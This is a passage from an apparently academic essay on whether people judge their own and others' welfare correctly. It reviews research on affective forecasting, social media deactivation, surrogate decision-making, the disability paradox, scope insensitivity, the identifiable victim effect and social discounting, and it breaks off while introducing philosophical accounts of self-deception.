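
*Focalism* (Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues, 2000) tested this on 88 students who followed college football. Some weeks before a big match, the students predicted how happy they would be on the day of the match and the days after it, both if their team won and if it lost. About half of them first estimated how many hours they would spend in class, studying, eating and so on during a day shortly after the match. These students predicted milder feelings than the others for the three days after the match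 and expected to think about it less. Their predictions for the day itself hardly differed from the other group's, as one would expect if fans think mostly about the match that day but are busy with other things afterwards.

The other cause is that people adapt faster than they expect. They find excuses for a failure or decide that they never much wanted what they lost. Gilbert and colleagues call these habits a psychological immune system and argue that people overlook it when predicting their feelings because it works only when they don't notice it.

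The losing voters show how this might happen. Before the election they rated George Bush 2.93 out of 7 as a future governor, and they expected their rating to stay the same if he won. A month after his victory they rated him 3.60, though he had not yet taken office. In a laboratory test, some students received an unflattering verdict on their personality and others imagined receiving one. The verdict came from either a computer program or a team of skilled clinicians. People should recover more easily from a computer's verdict because it is easier to dismiss, but the students who imagined the verdict expected to feel equally bad in both cases.

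### Whether people were answering the same question

In most of these studies, people imagined an event and then predicted how happy they would be "in general" some time later. After the event, researchers asked them how happy they were in general, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argue that people interpret the same wording differently on the two occasions. Someone who has just imagined her candidate losing will think the researcher is asking how she will feel about the loss. When she is asked later, with no mention of the election, she reports her ordinary mood.

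This explanation is easy to confuse with focalism. In focalism, a person understands that the question is about her overall mood but wrongly expects the event to dominate it. On Levine and colleagues' account, she misunderstands the question and gives a good answer to a different one.

The researchers tested their account during the 2008 American presidential election with 394 students who favoured one of the candidates. When they later asked the students how happy they were in general, supporters of both Barack Obama and John McCain had exaggerated how strongly they would feel. When they asked instead how happy the students were about Obama's victory, the exaggeration disappeared. McCain's supporters felt about as bad as they had predicted, and Obama's felt slightly better than they had predicted.

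In a follow-up, the researchers put a similar question to 200 students and asked how they had understood it. Of those who had read "in general, how happy will you feel?", 75 to 81 per cent, depending on the wording of the options, thought it was about the election result. The misreading is common, but its effect on the predictions looks smaller. With one of the two wordings of the options, students who misread the question predicted a happiness of 7.74 out of 9, compared with 7.04 for those who read it as intended.

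Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that people do exaggerate the initial strength of their feelings. They objected mainly that a meta-analysis by Levine and colleagues left out contrary studies and misclassified others. The disagreements over coding change the answer. For studies that asked people how they felt about an event straight after it, Levine and colleagues calculated an average bias of about zero, while Wilson and Gilbert calculated 0.50 standard deviations. Part of the gap depends on questions such as whether the price of a purchase counts as bad news for everyone who paid it.

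A further experiment is more informative than the argument over coding. In 1998, Gilbert and colleagues found that people overestimated how bad they would feel after reading a newspaper article about a child's death. The readers had answered a few neutral questions, such as how well written the article was, before they reported their feelings. Wilson and Gilbert thought such a short gap could not matter, because people would obviously still be thinking about the child. Levine and colleagues tested this in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013). One group of 94 people read a summary and predicted how bad they would feel after the full article, and three other groups read the article and reported their feelings at different points.

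| Group | Distress, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Predicted from a summary | 4.92 |
| Reported at once | 4.33 |
| Reported after the neutral questions | 3.41 |
| Reported after a neutral two-minute video | 2.93 |

The forecasts were close for the moment after reading, but far too high for two minutes later. The gap of 0.59 points at the first measurement could be chance. But with about ninety people in each group, the test would miss a real gap of that size at least half the time, so it does not show that the forecasts were exact.

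The experiment makes it hard to claim that a short distraction changes nothing. It also shows how fast a feeling can fade, which is part of what Gilbert and Wilson had said people fail to foresee. A person who avoids sad news because she thinks it will spoil her afternoon has made a mistake even if she knows how the first minute will feel. Levine and colleagues agree that people overestimate the effect of events on their overall mood, but they reject the broader claim that people don't know how strongly they will feel about the events themselves.

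Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, asked 643 students waiting for an exam grade separate questions about how they would feel. On nine-point scales, the students overestimated their happiness or unhappiness by 2.02 points when asked, ambiguously, how they would feel "in general". They overestimated how often they would have feelings about the grade by 1.16 points, its effect on their mood by 0.55, and the strength of their feelings about it by 0.36. People seem to know fairly well how much a bad grade will hurt when they think of it, but they expect to think of it more often than they do.

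The small figure for mood needs some caution. Two days after the grade, students judged how much it had affected their mood, rather than simply reporting their mood. A student who believes that grades matter a lot may give a high answer both before and after, whatever her mood was.

### Getting the size wrong and the order right

A forecast can be too high and still be useful. Absolute accuracy is how close the predicted level is to the level a person later reports. Relative accuracy is how closely higher forecasts go with higher reports. Suppose a woman predicts a happiness of 80 out of 100 for a weekend with friends and 60 for one at home, but would actually feel 65 and 55. Both forecasts are too high, but she picks the better weekend.

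Her exaggeration may still lead her to pay too much for the train, because she thinks the trip is worth 20 points of happiness when it is worth 10. The academics in the tenure study exaggerated even more. They predicted that tenure would make a difference of about 2.5 points in the first five years, but the actual difference between the two groups was about 0.5. If they wanted to be happier, they were right to want tenure, but perhaps not to give up their weekends for it. The size of their exaggeration is very uncertain, because one of the groups had only seven people.

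Relative accuracy was modest but better than chance in earlier studies. Levine and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 16 studies in which the average correlation between predicted and experienced emotion was 0.28. If both follow a bell curve, someone who predicts above-average happiness has about a 59 per cent chance of being happier than average. In their own election study, the correlation reached 0.89 when people reported their feelings about the result. But that figure combines supporters of both candidates, and predicting that Obama's supporters would be happier requires little self-knowledge.

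### Ordinary days

Most forecasts people make about their feelings concern everyday events like tomorrow's meeting, rather than rare ones like elections and break-ups. Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, had 209 people in Australia rate their feelings on their phones nine times a day for a week. Each evening they also rated how they had felt that day overall and predicted how they would feel the next day, on scales from 0 to 100.

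People overestimated how positive they would feel the next day by only 2 to 3 points. Their forecasts of negative feelings almost exactly matched their evening summaries of the day, but were 5.7 points higher than the average of their moment-to-moment reports.

The reason is that people remembered their days as worse than they had rated them at the time. Moeck and colleagues suggest that forecasts and evening ratings agree because both draw on memory. If so, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right, since the same errors of memory could affect both. The momentary ratings may also underrepresent bad moments, because participants missed nearly three in ten of them and someone in the middle of a quarrel is unlikely to stop and fill in a survey.

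Which measure is better depends partly on what welfare is. For a hedonist, the momentary ratings are closer to what matters. Someone who thinks a person's own view of her life matters more could prefer the evening summary, and would then find little wrong with the forecasts.

Moeck and colleagues conclude that people are reasonably accurate at predicting their feelings in everyday life. This seems fair for the next day, but it is too generous for the week ahead. At the start of the study, participants predicted an average of 39.7 points of negative feeling for the coming week. Their momentary reports averaged 23.7, and even their end-of-week summaries averaged only 31.6.

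Day-to-day changes in people's feelings were also harder to predict than differences between people. Someone whose forecasts of positive feeling were typically 10 points higher than other people's also tended to report about 8 points more. But when a person predicted a day 10 points better than her own usual forecast, it turned out only about 2.6 points better than her usual day. A cheerful person can predict her usual mood well just by knowing that she is cheerful, but to choose well between two plans for Thursday, she has to know how differently they would affect her.

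The second study suggests that people do better when they have a particular event in mind. Each morning for two weeks, 69 college students and Stanford alumni named the thing they were least looking forward to and predicted, on a scale from 1 to 5, how it would make them feel. In the evening they reported how it had made them feel. They overestimated their negative feelings by 0.16 points and underestimated their positive ones by 0.15. They overestimated boredom and anxiety by about twice as much as negative feelings overall, but their forecasts of sadness and disgust were about right. This time, people predicted how their own feelings would vary from day to day better than they predicted how their feelings would differ from other people's. If someone expected an event to be one point worse than her usual, it was about half a point worse.

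These events were mild, with predicted negative feelings averaging 1.86 out of 5. The researchers also had to leave out dreaded events that clearly never happened, since nobody could rate them, though a full account of needless worry would include them.

The direction of people's errors matters as much as their size, because averaging many people's forecasts doesn't remove an error they share. Patel and Urry (2024), in *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, reviewed recent studies and found overestimates, underestimates and accurate forecasts of feelings. In the studies they list, people overestimated bad feelings far more often than they underestimated them, but overestimated and underestimated good feelings about equally often. So there is much better evidence for a general bias towards dread than for one towards hope.

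### Paying people to leave social media

A forecasting study cannot show directly that someone chose badly, because nobody sees how the alternative would have turned out. An academic who got tenure, for example, never learns how she would have felt without it. An experiment can make that comparison for a group by randomly assigning some people to go without something they normally choose.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind. Before the 2020 American election, the researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who used the platform for at least 15 minutes a day and had agreed to leave it for 25 dollars a week. They offered 150 dollars to a randomly chosen 27 per cent to stay away for six weeks. The rest got 25 dollars to stay away for the first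 week only, so that everyone went through a deactivation. Afterwards, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

Those who left Facebook for longer scored 0.060 standard deviations better on a combined index of the three feelings. For Instagram the improvement was 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the many other outcomes they tested. An improvement of 0.060 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. For comparison, Allcott and colleagues give a figure of 0.27 for the average psychological treatment, more than four times as large.

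The experiment also mostly compares these platforms with other apps, because people who left Facebook spent most of their freed-up time on other apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it there. It gives little evidence about how the platforms compare with an evening out. Participants also knew they were being paid to quit, which may have influenced their answers, though the short deactivation in the comparison group reduces this risk.

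A review that pooled other experiments on social media breaks found no significant change in positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction, according to PsyPost. This does not contradict the large experiment, because small effects are hard to detect. A simple two-group experiment needs about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, and Allcott and colleagues' study was about twenty times the size of the largest before it. Together, the two results suggest that leaving has a very small effect, or none, on the average user.

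Most of this evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe. *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) announces a field experiment across many countries, after pilots with 894 people in three of them.

Even a small benefit from quitting Facebook raises the question of why people don't quit without being paid. If they use it to feel good, then on average they are making a slight mistake. But the experiment did not record their predictions of how they would feel without it, so it can't show that wrong predictions caused the mistake. Some may know that it does them no good and open it out of habit. Others may use it for something besides their mood, such as news of a sister's children.

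### A trap without a mistake

Another explanation is that nobody has misjudged anything. Each person may be right to use a product given that everyone else does, even though they would all be better off if it did not exist.

Suppose that a student's life goes as follows, in arbitrary units of how much she prefers each situation.

| Situation | Value to her |
|---|---|
| Everyone uses the app, including her | 4 |
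| Everyone uses the app except her | 1 |
| Nobody uses the app | 6 |

She joins, because 4 is better than 1. An economist who asks how much money she would need to give up the app while the other students keep it will find that it is worth 3 units to her, and will count it as a benefit. But she is 2 units worse off than she would be if the app did not exist. If every student is in the same position, they will all use the app and wish it did not exist. She has made no error of judgement, and better forecasting would not get her out of this situation.

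Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for this pattern among American college students, in experiments where their answers had real financial consequences. By the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given, TikTok and Instagram made the students better off. When the researchers also counted the harm the platforms do to people who stay off them, the result turned negative. *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, a newsletter's summary of the research, reports that TikTok leaves 60 per cent of its users worse off and Instagram 46 per cent. According to the 2023 version of the paper, fear of missing out plays an important part. Bursztyn and colleagues think luxury brands can work similarly, since going without them may lower a person's status once others have them.

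This result and the deactivation experiment are only loosely consistent. If leaving while others stayed meant painful exclusion, people who deactivated Facebook should have felt worse, but they felt slightly better. Bursztyn and colleagues studied college students and measured what they preferred, whereas Allcott and colleagues studied adults who had agreed to leave for a modest payment and measured how they felt. Students may dread being left out more than they would suffer from it, which would be another example of the impact bias and would help keep them in the trap.

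Her wish that the app did not exist could also be mistaken. She is guessing about a world that most students have never known as adults, and she may forget the other apps that would take TikTok's place. A test would have to remove a platform from a whole community at once and then ask people how they felt. Allcott and colleagues note that the effects of doing so could differ from the ones they found.

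### Wanting something other than a good feeling

The forecasting studies treat a person's later feelings as the test of whether she wanted the right thing. Wilson and colleagues, for example, use the word "miswanting" for cases in which an event pleases or upsets people less than they expected. A hedonist can accept that definition, but people also want things other than happiness. Suppose a historian wants tenure so that she can write a book about the plague. She gets it, writes the book, and is no happier than a colleague who left academia. If she wanted the book rather than happiness, she has made no mistake. The same goes for a man who asks for an honest diagnosis and feels worse for having it, if he wanted the truth more than peace of mind.

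Defenders of the research can reply that few people are like the historian. Gilbert and colleagues hold that people act largely on predictions of how events will make them feel. If that is right, most people who chase tenure are chasing happiness, and a bad forecast frustrates a desire they really have. But the researchers assumed this motive without testing it. They asked academics how happy tenure would make them, but not whether that was why they wanted it.

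On a desire-based theory, then, the impact bias leads to a mistake only where someone wants a thing for the feeling they expect from it. This probably covers a lot of ordinary life, including holidays, most purchases and many of the small dreads in Moeck and colleagues' second study. It covers less of what people do for their children, their work or their religion. If only informed desires count, as some versions of the theory hold, we can test a given case by telling the person what usually happens and seeing whether she still wants the thing. An academic who learns that tenure makes little difference to happiness and still pursues it was not relying on a forecast that it would make her happy.

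The small gain from leaving Facebook matters less for the same reason. It gives someone who logs in to cheer herself up a reason to stop, but someone who logs in to organise a strike might reasonably ignore it.

The evidence for the collective trap holds up best under a desire theory of welfare, because Bursztyn and colleagues measured preferences. If users would rather the platform did not exist, a desire theorist has to count its existence against their welfare, whatever it does to their mood. She can also say that each user chose sensibly. On her theory, the trap seriously reduces welfare without any individual error, and no record of individual choices would show it.

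Adaptation is harder for her to classify. The Texas voters who warmed to Bush within a month of his win had wanted him to lose. If what they wanted when they voted is what matters, his win was bad for them even though they were later content with it. If their later wishes matter instead, it was less bad than they had feared. With better forecasting, they would have known in advance that they would warm to him, but not whether this made his victory any better for them.

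## Whether people judge other people's welfare correctly

People often have to judge how well someone else is doing or what that person would want. A son, for example, may have to decide whether his unconscious mother would accept a ventilator. He may be mistaken about what she wants, or he may know and give her wishes too little weight, perhaps because he is tired of hospital visits.

Researchers can look for the first kind of error by comparing the son's answer with his mother's. The second kind is harder to study, because no survey shows how much weight her wishes deserve.

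### Relatives who decide for a patient

When patients cannot decide for themselves, doctors usually ask a relative, known as a surrogate, what the patient would have wanted. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes how researchers test whether surrogates know. A patient who can still decide for herself imagines a scenario, such as a stroke that has left her in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine, and says which treatments she would want. Her relative separately guesses her answers. A review of 16 such studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates.

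Surrogates guessed patients' wishes correctly 68 per cent of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate*. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than next of kin assigned by law.

Whether 68 per cent is a good score depends on how much patients' answers vary. If nearly all patients want the same thing, a surrogate can score well without knowing anything about the particular patient. For example, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* tested 200 pairs on four choices about treating a stroke with a clot-dissolving drug. The last column below gives the score from guessing the most common answer for every patient.

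| Choice | Relatives correct | Most common answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| The drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| A clot-removal procedure or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| A standard clinical trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |
| An adaptive clinical trial or the drug | 49% | 58% |

The relatives did slightly worse than this crude rule every time, though they had no way of knowing which answer was most common. In the last three scenarios, they more often turned down an option the patient wanted than accepted one she did not want. For the standard trial, 17 per cent of relatives wrongly refused and 9 per cent wrongly accepted. But decisions about joining a trial are unfamiliar to most families, and relatives may know more about a patient's wishes on life support.

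The evidence is mixed on whether families do better if they talk about these things in advance. The review of 16 studies found no significant benefit, but *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists two small studies from the 1990s that did find one. In one, surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient discuss her values with a researcher. *I Wish I Knew* suggests that such conversations mainly reduce the number of surrogates who say they don't know.

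Some errors may have causes other than ignorance. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. They also differed from their partners in their willingness to take risks, so even someone who understood what their partner valued could answer wrongly.

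Surrogates shouldn't be expected to be right every time. People reversed about one in seven of their own verdicts on the trolley-like dilemmas after a week, and if patients are similarly changeable, even a perfect surrogate would miss some answers. Patients' answers are also predictions. A healthy woman who says she would rather die than live with severe paralysis is predicting what that life would be like without having experienced it.

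### Healthy people and life with a disability

People with disabilities often rate their lives highly, though able-bodied people often assume that such lives go much worse. Researchers call this mismatch the disability paradox. In 1999 Albrecht and Devlieger reported interviews with 153 disabled people, and 54.3 per cent of those with moderate to serious disabilities said their quality of life was good or excellent. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* cites this result and an earlier study in which over 70 per cent of stroke survivors called their health good or excellent.

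One explanation is focalism, which also distorts people's forecasts of their own feelings. Healthy people think of the stairs a wheelchair user can't climb and forget his friends, his work and his sense of humour. They also underestimate how far people adapt.

Another explanation is that patients and healthy people use the rating scale differently. A man of eighty who calls his health "good" may mean good for eighty. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* reports that people do compare themselves with others their age, and do answer differently when they know researchers are surveying them as patients, but that these effects cannot be the main reason for the gap.

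Patients may also interpret questions about quality of life differently from healthy people. *A Matter of Taste?* studied people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, who were living with a feeding tube. Asked about their quality of life, they described the good things they still experienced and treated their handicaps as given. A healthy person asked the same question probably subtracts what the disease has taken away. If so, the patient who calls that life good and the healthy person who calls it bad could both be right.

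The size of the gap is also uncertain because of the methods used to study it. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* describes two meta-analyses. The larger found a significant difference between patients' and the public's ratings, but the smaller did not. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, argue that most of the reported differences probably come from how researchers measure health. Healthy people probably underestimate how content disabled people are, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

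*Whom should we ask?* reviews the arguments over whose ratings to trust, including two opposing views of adaptation. Some writers think illness can give people a wiser idea of health, while others think patients protect their happiness by wanting only what they can still get. A hedonist need not choose between these views, since the happiness is real either way. An objective list theorist may say that a contented person has still lost something, but she too can accept that healthy people are wrong if they think most blind people are miserable.

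Whether a health service relies on patients' ratings or the public's affects which treatments it pays for. Health economists often give each year of life a score between 0, for death, and 1, for full health. Suppose the public scores a year with some condition at 0.5 and patients score it at 0.8. A cure then adds 0.5 for each year by the public's ratings, but only 0.2 by the patients'. This is why *Consideration of the limitations of cost-effectiveness analysis for severe-rare disease drugs* warns that patients' ratings can make a treatment look less valuable than it is. But patients' ratings make a drug that keeps people alive without curing them look more valuable, because each extra year counts for 0.8 instead of 0.5.

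### The value of a cup of hot chocolate

People may also misjudge much smaller effects on others. In *A Little Good Goes an Unexpectedly Long Way*, Kumar and Epley offered hot chocolate to 84 people at a Chicago skating rink and encouraged them to give it to a stranger, which 75 did. On average, the givers predicted that the stranger's mood would be 2.73 on a scale from −5 to 5, where 0 meant no different from normal. The strangers reported an average of 3.52. The two groups differed more over how "big" the act was, which givers rated 3.76 out of 10 and recipients rated 7.00.

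The givers were right that the drink would please people but underestimated how much. As Kumar said in Fortune's *Acts of kindness have a bigger impact on well-being than you think* (2022), "People aren't way off base." Students who did favours of their own choosing and people who posted a friendly card made the same underestimate. In the card study, the difference in mood was only just statistically significant, and 42 per cent of the recipients contacted did not reply or had not yet received a card, whereas every recipient at the rink answered.

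In the rink study, the experimenter urged the givers to give the drink away, but told the strangers only that the giver could have kept it and had chosen not to. The strangers may therefore have thought the act more generous than it was. Some may also have exaggerated their pleasure out of politeness.

Scientific American's *Kindness Can Have Unexpectedly Positive Consequences* reports that people accurately predicted how much others would like a cupcake they received for taking part in a study, but underestimated the pleasure when it was given as an act of kindness. Kumar and Epley think givers concentrate on the object and overlook the warmth that the gift conveys. The comparison makes it less likely that politeness alone explains the underestimate, though people may still feel more obliged to sound delighted with a present than with a payment.

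If the finding is right, people who want to be kind will perform fewer kind acts than they would if they knew the effects of those acts. Most students in the first study did say they performed such acts less often than they would like.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The second kind of error is giving welfare the wrong weight even when one knows what is at stake. One test is whether people are willing to give up more to help when there are more victims. Scope insensitivity is the failure to give up more, or enough more, as the number of victims rises.

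In the best-known experiment, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked people at two shopping malls near Atlanta how much they would pay for covers to keep migrating birds out of ponds of waste oil (*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, 1992). Three groups read questionnaires that differed only in the number of bird deaths the covers would prevent each year.

| Deaths prevented each year | Average payment | Median payment |
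|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 |

When the number of birds rose a hundredfold, the average payment rose by a tenth. Even that rise could be due to chance, because the answers varied so widely that the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 21 dollars to a rise of about 37 dollars.

Nobody should expect payments to rise in proportion to the number of birds, because a hundred times 80 dollars is 8,000 dollars, and few people can spare that much for birds. Many may also have treated the question as an appeal for a good cause and named a sum like those they usually give. This would explain the identical medians, but it would also make the sums poor evidence of the value of a bird.

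A second experiment, on oil spills, supports this suspicion. When people could name any sum, 3 per cent offered 1,000 dollars or more to reduce the damage. When people had to answer yes or no to paying 1,000 dollars, 34 per cent said yes. If people had a settled view of what reducing the damage was worth, their answers would not differ this much between the two formats.

Exxon paid for the research after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. The company expected government officials to use such surveys to calculate what it owed, so it stood to gain if the surveys proved unreliable. The researchers say that Exxon did not influence the design. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, the economist Richard Carson replied to critics of the method that more than thirty other tests had compared separate groups of people. Defenders of the surveys accept that some produce scope insensitivity,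 but argue that careful design can usually avoid it. So the bird study shows that people can ignore a hundredfold difference, but not that they always do. People who pay a little more for a much larger rescue pass the usual statistical test of scope sensitivity, but this doesn't show that they give each life a sensible weight.

### One child or millions

Psychologists have long thought that people also care more about a particular victim than about victims described by statistics. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people at an American university five dollars each to complete a survey, then invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some read statistics about hunger in Africa, while others saw a photograph of a little girl and read about her. Those who read about the girl gave an average of $2.83, and those who read the statistics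 gave $1.17.

Small and colleagues call the pattern a bias because it is inconsistent. They do not say that people give too much to the girl or too little to the millions, because there is no correct amount to give. They also told half the participants about the inconsistency before asking for money. This made giving more consistent, but only by cutting donations to the girl to 1.36 dollars, while donations to statistical victims stayed almost unchanged at 1.26 dollars.

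A letter about a girl differs from a page of statistics in many ways besides the number of victims. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, had already tried to isolate the effect. They asked people to donate towards a house for a poor family and said either that the charity had already chosen the family or that it would choose one later. Neither version gave details about the family, but people gave more when it had already been chosen.

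This "identifiable victim effect" has not held up well. A 2016 meta-analysis of 41 estimates found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and the help people offered. That is about a tenth of a standard deviation, whereas the gap between the girl and the statistics was over eight-tenths. Gilad Feldman, a psychologist who has run several replications, reports that the largest study in the meta-analysis, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004. When he and his colleagues reanalysed the estimates and corrected for unpublished results, the average fell to 0.002.

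The same team then repeated the experiment with the girl. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as a failed replication. The team found no effect, and given the margin of error, identification could explain at most 0.3 per cent of the variation in people's responses. Feldman describes the study as a conceptual replication, meaning it tested the same idea without copying every detail, so the original result might still hold in its own setting. But one experiment with about thirty people in each group is weak evidence against a much larger body of research.

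Other findings also count against the effect. In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, photographs and descriptions of a child affected people's feelings but did not make them more willing to donate. Feldman lists an experiment in which three adults attracted more help than one, and another in which people gave more as the number of affected children rose. *What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?*, which combined 21 earlier reviews, still lists a focus on individual beneficiaries among the best-supported ways to raise money, but a review of reviews can repeat the publication bias in the original studies. The claim that people reliably value one named victim above many unnamed ones no longer has good support, though a charity may still have good reasons to put a child on its poster. Language models may show the pattern more strongly than people,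 since Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, found a larger effect across 16 models than the meta-analysis found in humans.

### Strangers, foreigners and animals

Better evidence exists that people care less about others the further away they are socially. In experiments on social discounting, participants imagine a list of people from the closest to the most distant and choose between money for themselves and money for someone on the list. Generosity falls quickly at first and then more slowly, roughly in line with the formula

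weight = 1 ÷ (1 + *kN*),

where *N* is the person's place on the list and *k* measures how steeply the participant's concern declines. If *k* is 0.05, a value chosen for illustration, the tenth person gets a weight of 0.67 and the hundredth 0.17. Such experiments measure what people will give up, however, and a participant may give a stranger nothing while believing that the stranger's happiness matters as much as anyone's.

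Giving to foreigners is harder to interpret. Someone who gives only to a local food bank may care less about people abroad, or she may doubt that her money would reach them. If such doubts explained most of the difference between local and foreign giving, good evidence that a charity works should increase donations. Hornsey, Spence and Chapman (2026), in *Meta-analyses on charitable giving clarify evidence for empathic and effective altruism*, found that people give more to charities they consider effective, with a correlation of 0.42. But people may call a charity effective because they already like it. When experimenters varied a charity's effectiveness, giving hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.03 and a margin of error from −0.10 to 0.17. This makes it less likely that people keep their money at home because they doubt that charities abroad are effective, though the result does not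 test giving to foreigners directly.

The two kinds of error are particularly easy to confuse with animals, because a person's shopping looks the same either way. Someone who pays little attention to the suffering of chickens may believe that chickens suffer less than people do, which is a factual belief and could be false. Or she may accept that the suffering is as bad for the chicken as it would be for a person, but hold that it counts for less because the victim is a bird.

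Species alone does not determine how much people care. Small and colleagues mention that people gave more than $48,000 to rescue a dog stranded on a ship near Hawaii. Many people who would never keep a dog in a narrow crate buy pork from pigs kept in one. They may believe that pigs feel less than dogs, but few have looked into whether that is true.

### When unequal weight is a mistake

On an impartial view of ethics, equal amounts of welfare count equally, no matter whose they are. The main argument for this view is that pain is bad because of how it feels to whoever is in pain, which doesn't depend on who is watching. If this view is right, the falling curve in the discounting experiments reflects a very large moral error that nearly everyone makes.

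Many philosophers reject this view because they think people have special duties to those close to them. A father who tosses a coin to decide whether to rescue his daughter or a stranger's fails his daughter by treating the two children equally. If these philosophers are right, some of the extra weight that people give to family and friends is correct, and a person who gave them none would be making a mistake.

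The two views disagree less in practice than in theory. An impartialist can approve of parents who put their own children first, because parents usually know what their children need and children do badly without special attention. She disagrees with defenders of special duties when favouring one's own does more harm than good. Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, calls a preference weak if it decides between two projects that do equal good, and strong if it leads people to choose the one that does less. A weak preference for one's own town doesn't reduce the total good done, so an impartialist has little to object to. A strong one means that fewer people get help, and defenders of special duties have to say how many fewer they would accept.

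Special duties also justify less than people sometimes assume. They concern what someone ought to do, not how bad an outcome is. The father can save his daughter first and still admit that the other girl's death would be just as great a loss. His duty to his daughter does not justify thinking that the loss would be smaller because the other girl is not his.

Whether such duties extend to a whole country is more controversial. Citizens pay into the same pensions and live under the same laws, which could give them obligations to each other that they do not owe to foreigners. But those obligations would not easily justify spending a fortune on a minor benefit at home when a cheap medicine would save lives abroad. Some people see shared humanity as a similar tie that entitles humans to put other humans first. Critics reply that racists once said the same about race, and that a tie has to involve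 more than belonging to the same category. Defenders can point instead to the plans and relationships that most humans have and chickens lack, but this is a claim about how much each victim stands to lose, which an impartialist can accept.

No tie of this kind explains why a stranger's dog should matter more than a pig. Someone who believes the two suffer equally, and has no relationship with either, needs another reason to treat them differently. A promise to look after the dog could be one, but affection for dogs in general is not enough on either view.

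The oil-spill experiment shows an even clearer mistake. One group of shoppers put a value on a programme to reduce the damage from small spills. Another group valued a programme that included the first, described in exactly the same words, and also reduced the damage from large spills. The second group was not willing to pay more, and when people named their own sums, the average was higher for small spills alone. This is inconsistent both for an impartialist and for someone who puts her own coast first, because the larger programme includes everything either of them cares about in the smaller one. Their answers could be consistent only if they thought the extra protection was worthless or did not believe it would work.

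The two groups were different people, so the experiment does not show that any individual contradicted herself. But if the groups were alike and the result was not chance, some people must value the larger programme no more than the part. Most of them would probably correct this at once if they saw both prices together, which is a good sign that they would regard it as a mistake rather than one of their values.

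On both views, factual errors are also mistakes, and special duties make them more serious. If a son owes his mother more than he owes a stranger, it matters more that he knows what she would want. His love gives him a reason to get it right, but relatives in the surrogate studies were still wrong about a third of the time.

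## Self-deception and its effect on moral self-knowledge

Some mistakes benefit the person who makes them. If a woman who believes she pays her cleaner well found out otherwise, she would have to pay more or think less of herself, which may be one reason she never finds out. By contrast, a son who guesses wrongly about his mother's wishes usually gains nothing from his mistake.

Self-deception means holding or protecting a false or unsupported belief because one is motivated to hold it. It could badly distort people's beliefs about themselves, since most people care whether they are fair or honest. It could also mislead anyone who tries to learn people's values by asking them, because the answers depend on how well people know their own conduct and motives.

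### The puzzle of lying to oneself

The word "self-deception" suggests a lie in which the liar and the victim are the same person. When one person lies to another about whether a shop is open, the liar knows it is shut and the victim comes to believe it is open. Someone who did this to herself would have to believe both things at once. She would also have to carry out a plan to trick herself while knowing the plan, which would usually make it fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) calls these problems the static and the dynamic paradox, and reports that a minority of philosophers doubt whether self-deception is possible.

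Philosophers who think people deceive themselves intentionally usually try to separate the deceiver from the victim, and one way is to separate them in time. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, an official destroys the records of her crimes and writes false diary entries, expecting to forget that she did so. When investigators arrive a year later, she reads her diary and sincerely believes she is innocent. Other philosophers divide the mind, so that one part hides its beliefs and intentions from the rest.

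The philosopher Alfred Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, accepts that a forgetful person could trick herself with a diary, but argues that ordinary self-deception involves no lie. His main example is Sam, who has long and reasonably believed that his wife Sally would never have an affair. Lately she comes home late twice a week and makes excuses to go out after dinner, and a friend has seen her at the theatre with a Mr Jones. Sam reasons that she would hide an affair, so her being seen in public with Jones shows that she is innocent. He asks her for an explanation and accepts it. He never decides to fool himself and never believes that she is unfaithful, but his desire for her to be faithful affects which facts he notices and how he interprets them.

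Mele offers four conditions that are together enough for someone to deceive herself into a new belief. In slightly simpler words, they are these.

1. The belief is false.
2. She treats evidence that bears on it in a way that her motives bias.
3. This biased treatment causes her to form the belief, and not through some freak chain of events.
4. The evidence she has supports the opposite belief better.

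He does not think the last condition is always necessary, because a person can also deceive herself by avoiding unwelcome evidence, so that the evidence she has seen does favour her belief. He later added the conditions that she believes there is a significant chance she is wrong and that she mistakenly thinks she has reasoned properly about the matter.

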